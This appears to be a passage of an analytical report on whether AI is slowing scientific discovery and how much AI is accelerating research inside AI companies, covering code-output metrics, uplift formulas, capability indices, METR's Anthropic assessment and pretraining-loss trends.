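The claim that ideas are running out rests on weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues count a noun as a live idea if it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. They report that the number of live ideas grew after each breakthrough and then fell below the expected ceiling, more sharply each time. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. But *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can develop new methods using familiar words.

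The curves are also based on too little data. For the cycle from 2012 to 2017, Lu and colleagues fitted a curve with six adjustable numbers to about six yearly values, so it could match almost any pattern. Their data come from a December 2025 snapshot, which probably lacks many recent papers. Without those papers, some nouns could miss the ten-paper threshold and seem to disappear, which may explain some of the latest decline. Lu and colleagues say that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion.

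Even if the crowding is real, it doesn't have to slow progress at first. AI models improved rapidly while the field was concentrating on transformers. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry about what will be left to build the next approach from. The harm would then appear only when the current approach stops improving.

Research grants provide more direct evidence that AI use is associated with less distinctive ideas. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, by Qian, Wen and colleagues, used about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities, including rejected ones, and public records of funded grants. The study estimated AI use from the wording of each abstract and measured how much the abstract differed from projects the same agency had funded the year before.

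They then compared proposals and grants from the same investigator. Funded projects with high AI use were about 5 percentile points less distinctive than those with low use at the National Science Foundation (NSF), and about 4 points less distinctive at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding at the NIH, but no more likely at the NSF.

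AI's writing style probably doesn't explain the lower distinctiveness. Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, and the abstracts remained about as distinctive as before. But investigators may use AI more for proposals that were already safe, so the study can't show that AI made the ideas less distinctive.

AI has opportunities to influence which topics scientists study. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask it to propose what to investigate, though they usually bring their own idea when they develop a specific question. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) suggests what may happen if AI makes more of these choices. It describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Times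 Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they needed human guidance. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models, and most experiments involved fairly small language models, so the setup itself limited variety.

Similar studies can also share the same mistakes. The simulation in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) assumes that AI increases the number of studies but makes their errors more alike. A standard formula shows how much this matters when a field averages results from n studies whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

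effective number of independent studies = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 provide only as much information as 4.8 independent studies, and adding more such studies could never raise this above 5. A field could therefore learn less from a hundred correlated studies than from ten independent ones. The simulation doesn't show how strongly AI correlates errors in practice, but researchers could estimate this by giving the same questions to groups with and without AI.

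Better AI might reverse the crowding. *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, by Gans, models scientists who choose how far to go beyond what they know. They stay within the range where moderately capable AI can help, and may become less ambitious, but choose more novel questions once AI is sufficiently advanced. The grant study covered proposals for projects starting by 2025, so its findings may not apply to the AI systems of late 2026.

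### Harder problems

Breakthroughs could also stay flat if each one takes more work than the last. The main evidence for this is Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity is falling. Lu and colleagues roughly estimate that it halves every 13 years for research overall. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the discovery rate steady. If AI raised research effort once by 36%, the same percentage by which Kusumegi and colleagues found adopters' paper output rose on arXiv, it would make up for just under six years of this decline.

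Breakthroughs are difficult partly because scientists have more to learn before they can contribute. According to *and the great gears begin to turn*, half of all pioneering contributions now come after age 40, whereas younger scientists used to make more of them. AI may help by explaining unfamiliar fields or doing work that used to require years of training.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science is running out of easy discoveries. People have believed this before, including about physics in the 1890s, shortly before a revolution in the field. New fields such as genetics and computer science also bring new easy problems, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of easy discoveries can explain at most part of the slowdown within existing fields. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has also fallen across the whole economy, which includes new fields. Either new fields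 haven't opened fast enough to offset the decline, or economic growth is a poor measure of discovery.

Difficulty also depends on who is trying. In mathematics, AI did much more in 2026 than keep the discovery rate steady.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different patterns, so data on papers, topics and citations could help separate them.

| Explanation | Sign in favour | Sign against |
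|---|---|---|
| Less work on each paper | The same authors run fewer checks and follow-up experiments after adopting AI | Papers are as thorough as before |
| Too few readers | Strong new papers wait longer for citations where output grew most | Readers find strong papers as quickly as before |
| Crowding | Discoveries per researcher fall most in popular topics | Neglected topics decline just as much |
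| Harder problems | Discoveries take more effort even where output and topics haven't changed | The decline appears only where output surged |

Citations alone can't show whether a field is producing fewer strong papers or overlooking them. Experts could test this by judging random samples of papers from 2019 and 2026 without seeing names, dates or citation counts. Suppose a field published 1,000 papers in 2019 and 2,000 in 2026, and the experts rate 10% of the 2019 sample and 5% of the 2026 sample as strong. The field then produced about 100 strong papers in each year, which would explain a flat count of recognised breakthroughs. If the share stayed at 10%, the number of strong papers doubled to about 200, and a flat count would suggest that readers are missing them or need more time. Samples of about 400 papers from each year would be enough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

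In particle physics, the number of theoretical papers grew about twice as fast as the number of experimental ones in 2026, which makes the two useful to compare. If readers are the limit, strong theoretical papers from 2026 should take longer to gain citations, relative to strong experimental ones, than they did in earlier years. If thinner papers are the problem, the experts should rate theoretical papers lower than before. If harder problems are the cause, discovery should slow even in small fields where researchers rarely use AI and the number of papers never surged.

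## Code, experiments and researcher speed inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how this has changed their research. People at both companies now produce far more code than they did a year or two ago. But lines of code are an output count, so they can rise much faster than progress. Estimating how much progress the extra code represents requires assumptions that outsiders can't yet check.

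### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic counts the lines of code each contributor merges into the company's shared code per day. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this number stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024 and was 8 times as high in the second quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic calls the 8-fold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

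The figure is also an average over everyone who merged any code in the previous twelve months. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that it doesn't describe the median contributor. Suppose ten people each merge 100 lines a day. If one of them starts running many agents and merges 7,100 a day while the other nine still merge 100, the average rises 8-fold.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was 4 times as much, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had strong doubts about an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

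Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a person, but relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

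### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI published one set of figures in September and another in November. An agent workday is eight hours of running time for one AI agent.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Over $600 in mid-August | $2,400 in October |
| Agent workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 in mid-August | 5.7 in the November report |
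| Unaided success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |

The first two rows measure how much researchers use AI. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a growth rate that matches the fourfold rise between August and October. These numbers are closer to inputs than to results, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count.

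OpenAI's code and experiment counts grew at very different rates. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows the number of experiments per active experimenter at its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power by then. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer points out that in the November charts, code per contributor had risen about 8-fold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

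Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a large speed-up in AI research. That conclusion may be too strong, because researchers could be running larger or better-chosen experiments. But if code had been the main limit on the number of experiments, an 8-fold rise in code should have led to many more experiments.

Computing power is a more likely limit. In August, OpenAI introduced security restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power for a group of Astra training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used more computing power for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

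OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures. As AI takes over some tasks, researchers spend more time on the ones it can't do, and those tasks become bottlenecks. OpenAI says the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, since nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. It uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

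### What a 46% success rate means

The success rates come closer to measuring useful work, but they depend on which tasks people delegate. Suppose agents complete 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from 20% to 60% of what researchers delegate, the success rate rises from 22% to 46% even though the agents are no better. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

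The rate could also understate the agents' improvement, because OpenAI's September data show researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. It rose for both lengths of task while OpenAI was releasing better models, so the agents very likely improved.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate saves a researcher a lot of time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the researcher redoes every failed task. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes 2.56 hours, which is 1.17 times as fast as working by hand. At 46%, it takes 1.87 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast.

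AI agents' success varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that required writing code to run finished models. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

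Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such internal data show AI doing far worse on real work than on benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam says this is 133 times the task length that OpenAI's own data support. That implies a length of about 12 minutes. But some real tasks are impossible or badly specified, so people might not complete 80% of them either.

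### Researcher uplift and overall research speed-up

Researcher uplift covers only what one researcher achieves. Overall research speed-up is how many times faster a whole research effort progresses with AI, given the same computing power. The overall speed-up is normally smaller than the uplift, because researchers who work twice as fast still share the same chips and wait for the same experiments.

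Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped produce the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, use a similar measure in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), called the AI R&D progress multiplier. It compares two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI to improve its methods and one that is barred from using any AI from after 2024. Neither can add much computing power. If the restricted project needs N weeks to make as much progress as the other makes in one week, the multiplier is N.

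Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI able to do all the coding in AI research would make that coding about 100 times as fast but research progress only about 5 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the 5 rests heavily on intuition, but their measure of research progress is useful because it separates the effect of AI from the effect of buying more chips.

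Uplift can be "serial" or "parallel". A serial uplift of 2, the kind Kwa estimates, is as good as every researcher doing everything twice as fast. A parallel uplift of 2 is as good as having twice as many researchers, which usually helps less because two people can't finish a chain of dependent steps in half the time.

One of OpenAI's surveys gives a rough figure for parallel uplift. Among 101 respondents, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they would be indifferent to that trade, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, an uplift of 1.67. This is weak evidence because the trade was hypothetical.

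### Kwa's conversion

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out researcher uplift from Anthropic's 8-fold rise in code. The simplest version assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one:

researcher uplift = (rise in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

To convert this into an overall speed-up, Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives researchers' work a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45:

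overall speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (rise in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, the second term is 1, so the speed-up is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Under this formula, a company needs a researcher uplift of about 3.5 to double its pace of research. If coding takes half of research time, that requires about 12 times as much code as before.

The estimates of researcher uplift and overall speed-up are lower if AI has made code wordier. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten software developers' changes contained 1.83 times as many added lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, output has really risen by a factor of 8 ÷ 1.83, or 4.37. Researcher uplift is then 2.09, and the overall speed-up is 1.50.

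Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about half of the 8-fold rise. Code per contributor was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and newer models don't seem to write much wordier code. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 times would then be mostly real growth in output. Even if wordier code explained all of the first 2.5-fold rise, output would still have grown 3.2-fold, which implies an uplift of 1.79.

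### Why substitution matters little at 8 times

The conversion also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is higher the more easily coding can replace other research work. The simple formula assumes this elasticity is 1. Kwa tried other values and calculated how fast researchers would have to code, and how much of their time they would spend coding, to reach 8 times the output.

| Elasticity | Coding speed compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
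|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When coding is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time on it once it becomes faster. To write 8 times as much code in a third of the time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and they gain mainly by having more time for everything else. When coding is a good replacement, they spend more time on it, so part of the 8-fold rise in code comes from the extra time. In that case AI has sped up coding less, but each extra line is more useful. These differences almost cancel out, so the overall gain is nearly the same in both cases.

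They cancel this closely only because the rise is close to 7.4-fold, where a small change in the elasticity makes almost no difference. If code output reached 30 times its old level, the same model would give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. The conversion will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

Very low elasticities are hard to reconcile with the data. If researchers needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double their code output. To match the data at an elasticity of 0.3, they would have to code about 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa considers this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5. This conclusion assumes that researchers write only as much code as is worth their time. If they write much more than they need, the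 elasticity could be very low, and the uplift would be smaller than the model suggests.

### Is the extra code worth as much?

With AI, some code takes so little effort that people write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's tasks as a diagram, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have paid someone for four years to make them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

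Kwa modelled this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that AI speeds up the low-stakes work much more. If each made up half of coding time before AI, an 8-fold rise would mean that low-stakes coding became 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.49. Across the mixes that Kwa finds plausible, uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66, or from 1.84 to 2.08 if the code is also 1.83 times as wordy.

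Researchers may also keep generating code after it has stopped helping, because working with agents can be more fun than planning or reading. The developers in METR's trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff have more experience with AI than those developers had, but a count of merged lines can't show whether they stop generating code when it no longer helps.

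AI probably helps with more than coding. If it also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa gives the most weight to a figure of around 2.5 for coding agents alone, which would give an overall speed-up of about 1.66.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure and underestimates its weaknesses. Rush argues that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5-fold, which wouldn't support an uplift above 2. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. That same month, METR (2026) said code production was difficult to map to research productivity.

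The table applies the simple formula to these objections and varies the share of time spent coding. Kwa set that share at 50% after asking around.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Overall research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| The real rise in code is only 2.5-fold | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| Other work is also 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 | 1.90 |
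| Coding took 30% of research time | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| Coding took 70% of research time | 4.29 | 2.23 |

The uplift more than doubles when the share of time spent coding rises from 30% to 70%, but changes by only 6% when the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 2. The choice of 0.55 as the weight also matters, because with an uplift of 2.83, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the overall speed-up from 1.52 to 2.07. So the 8-fold rise in code is good evidence that researchers achieve more with AI, but it doesn't show whether the overall speed-up is 1.3 or 2.

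Companies could narrow this range with data they already have, such as how researchers divide their time. They could also measure code by the hours a person would need to write it instead of by lines. Epoch AI had three language models estimate those hours for each of about 7,500 code changes and took the median. This should reduce the effect of wordy code, although the models could see how many lines had changed. It doesn't correct for low-value code, because a useless tool can still take a person a week to write.

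### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up is lower than Kwa's main calculation suggests. When describing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company said the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Anthropic has not published the method behind this estimate.

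Kwa thinks the two estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. An uplift of 2.83 is well above 2, but it corresponds to an overall speed-up of only 1.77. Timing also helps explain the gap. In the first quarter, the last full quarter before Anthropic's statement, code per contributor was 5.8 times its old level. For that quarter, the same formulas give an overall speed-up of 1.62, or 1.37 if the code is 1.83 times as wordy. Both figures fit "well short of" a doubling better than 1.77 does.

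*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate had risen to at least 1.5 by late September.

Actual progress can speed up by much more than any of these numbers because companies also keep buying chips. In Kwa's example, a company's computing power grows 8-fold while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. Its research would go about 5.1 times as fast, with a factor of 2 coming from AI and about 2.5 from the extra chips. Someone who saw only the 5.1 could give AI too much credit.

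### Can AI make the discoveries?

Another approach is to give AI a research problem and see what it finds. AI does very well when someone else has set the goal and the score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

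Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after learning from correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

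People chose how results were scored in both tests, so neither shows whether AI can pick a worthwhile problem or recognise a good result without a score. Agents can speed up researchers without those abilities, as long as people supply the ideas and judge the results. Anthropic's staff already find that reviewing Claude's code has become a bottleneck. How much more agents can speed up researchers therefore depends on whether AI gets better at research judgement.

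Anthropic tested whether Claude could suggest better next steps than researchers chose, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude was shown the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared that suggestion with what the researcher did. The suggestion was judged better 51% of the time with the best model of November 2025 and 64% with Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview's suggestions would be judged better about 42% of the time overall, so always following them would probably make the research worse.

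There have been some signs of improvement since then. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop".

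## AI capability trends and forecasts of AI accelerating AI

Forecasting how far AI will speed up its own development requires estimating both how much faster software progress becomes when AI does more of the research and how much further progress each gain leads to.

Software progress is the part of AI progress that comes from better methods. It is measured by how much less computing power is needed to reach a given level of ability. If a 2026 model matches a 2025 model with a third of the computing power, methods became three times as efficient in a year. The rest of AI progress comes from using more chips. Multiplying the growth in chips by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute". A company that doubles both advances as far as it would have with four times the chips and the old methods.

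### When each gain brings another

A better method can let a company run more or better AI researchers, which then find the next improvement. If each gain leads to another half as large, the gains add up to twice the first one (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each gain leads to a larger one, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. The research organisation Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.

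Forethought also built a tool for the milder case, in which AI does the research but the gains shrink. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, describes its inputs:

- gL is the growth rate of the number of human AI researchers today.
- gC is the growth rate of computing power, which stays the same after automation.
- γ is the strength with which growth in computing power makes AI researchers more productive.
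- α is labour's share in software research. Computing power for experiments makes up the rest.
- r_cog is the strength of the feedback. Progress accelerates if it is above 1.

After automation, the research workforce grows at γ × gC instead of gL. In a simplified version of the calculation:

software speed-up = (α × γ × gC + (1 − α) × gC) ÷ (α × gL + (1 − α) × gC) × 1 ÷ (1 − r_cog)

Suppose the number of human researchers grows at 0.5 doublings a year and computing power at 2, with γ at 1 and α at 0.5. Research inputs then grow at 1.25 doublings a year before automation and 2 afterwards, which is 1.6 times as fast. With r_cog at 0.5, the feedback doubles that speedup to 3.2 times. If software provides half of all AI progress and chips the other half, overall progress becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 2.1 times as fast. Davidson's best guesses gave almost the same results, 3.3 times for software and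 2.1 overall.

| r_cog | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 4.5 times |
| Above 1 | Keeps accelerating | Keeps accelerating |

The result depends heavily on r_cog, which nobody has measured well. In the table, an r_cog of 0.5 doubles AI progress but produces no further gain, so a doubling would not by itself show that gains are compounding.

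### Why software progress is hard to measure

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. A company that tested the design only at the larger scale would attribute the whole fourfold gain to better methods, although most of it depended on having more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, such gains would run out, so the company would overestimate how much progress AI researchers could make without more chips. Davidson guesses that this error is small because companies compare methods every few months, and their computing power grows little in that time. Companies could settle the question by publishing these comparisons.

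It is also unclear what should count as a better method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were small and the tests fairly easy, so the split may differ at the largest scale. But if data matter this much, a company can speed up its "software progress" by spending more on data, without help from AI or new ideas about training.

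Public training contests use fixed hardware, which removes part of the problem, but they only cover small models. Most forecasters therefore start from the abilities of finished models and try to subtract the effect of computing power.

### Capability indices

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which calls an upward curve in such results the clearest sign of acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Around then, companies turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

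METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and saw internal test scores, computing budgets and staffing data. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

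Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggests this last figure could be lower because either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the rise. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic's pace of progress would have risen from 1 to only 1.18 without AI, instead of to 1.9, so AI would have made its progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is close to the company's September estimate of at least 1.5.

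Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case depends mainly on the index.

That index can also be read as showing a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but argues that scores for unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) refitted the data with both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and got a slope 1.63 times the old one. dprkay still thinks the current pace may be about double the old one, but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. The same post lists other possible causes of the faster pace. Of the eleven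 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, two named hiring as the largest factor or one of the two largest, and another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

### One speed-up per company

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the steeper slope in a late-2026 comment on the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When the ECI scores are separated by company, the 2024 slope break comes mainly from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast, overtook the others and so set the industry's trend line. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible in public scores.

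People usually attribute OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to large-scale training on reasoning. Nobody credited it to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. nostalgebraist asks why the same speed-up arriving later at Anthropic should need a different cause, given that the industry as a whole has not sped up twice and is not now moving four times as fast as it was at first.

This is a serious objection, and it is consistent with METR's allowance for other factors in late 2025. AI could still have played a role, because a new training method could have started the rise and research by AI could now be sustaining it. If reasoning training caused the rise, Anthropic's slope should stay near its new level, and OpenAI's should not steepen again. If AI agents caused it, both slopes should get steeper as the agents improve. OpenAI's ECI scores had shown no second break by early December, according to Techkoll's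 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which so far favours nostalgebraist's explanation.

For each new model, an AI company could list the improvements over the last one, how much computing power each improvement saves, and whether people or AI agents proposed and tested it. Training a model with an old recipe on the new computing budget would show how much of the gain came from added computing power, and leaving the new training method out of a smaller run would show how much came from the method.

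### What a doubling asks of researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much researcher uplift would be needed if METR is right that overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

1. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
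2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months it might need to be about 10 times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times. The agreement with the estimate of 10 is weaker evidence than it looks, because that estimate is very uncertain and people judge their own speed badly. In July, Kwa converted Anthropic's code output into an uplift of under 3 times.

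If uplift rises to 10 and stays there, progress speeds up for a while, then gradually slows towards its old rate as problems get harder. Progress stays fast only if uplift keeps rising, so forecasts need to include both the size of uplift and its growth.

### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it had to choose among 8 equally likely options. Because loss doesn't depend on benchmarks, it can still measure improvement after models have solved most of the test questions people can think of.

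In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

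The ratio is so high partly because the earlier line is almost flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

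The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes can explain the 2026 break. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied its accumulated research all at once, and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, the company's model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together.

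Loss can fall faster even when research hasn't sped up. Suppose a company finds improvements worth 0.06 in loss every year for three years, uses none of them for the first two, and puts them all into new models in the third. Its loss stays flat and then falls by 0.18 in a single year, although its research never sped up. gw doesn't claim to have proved that this happened, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing. A company can use up its backlog of improvements only once, so a fall that continued at the 2026 rate through 2027 would count strongly against gw's account.

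There are also doubts about the data. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could manipulate the loss if they agreed to limits based on it. They also repeat Pachocki's own caution that nobody knows how low loss can go. If loss were near its minimum, steady progress would look like a slowdown.

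Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

According to Techkoll, a METR note of 5 December offers a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while its capability scores did not. Models may differ in how well they use the long reasoning they write before answering, so a model could predict text much better without gaining as much on benchmarks. METR says it has reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

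Isolating software progress from these curves would require OpenAI to publish the computing power used to train each of the 13 models. If loss at a fixed computing budget also began falling seven times as fast, bigger training runs could not explain the speedup. AI's share of the speedup would still be unknown, because gw's stored-up human research would produce the same pattern.

### Task length

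METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task that an AI system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Epoch AI, the time horizon rose 40% faster after October 2024 than before. The length of tasks AI can complete bears directly on how much research it could take over.

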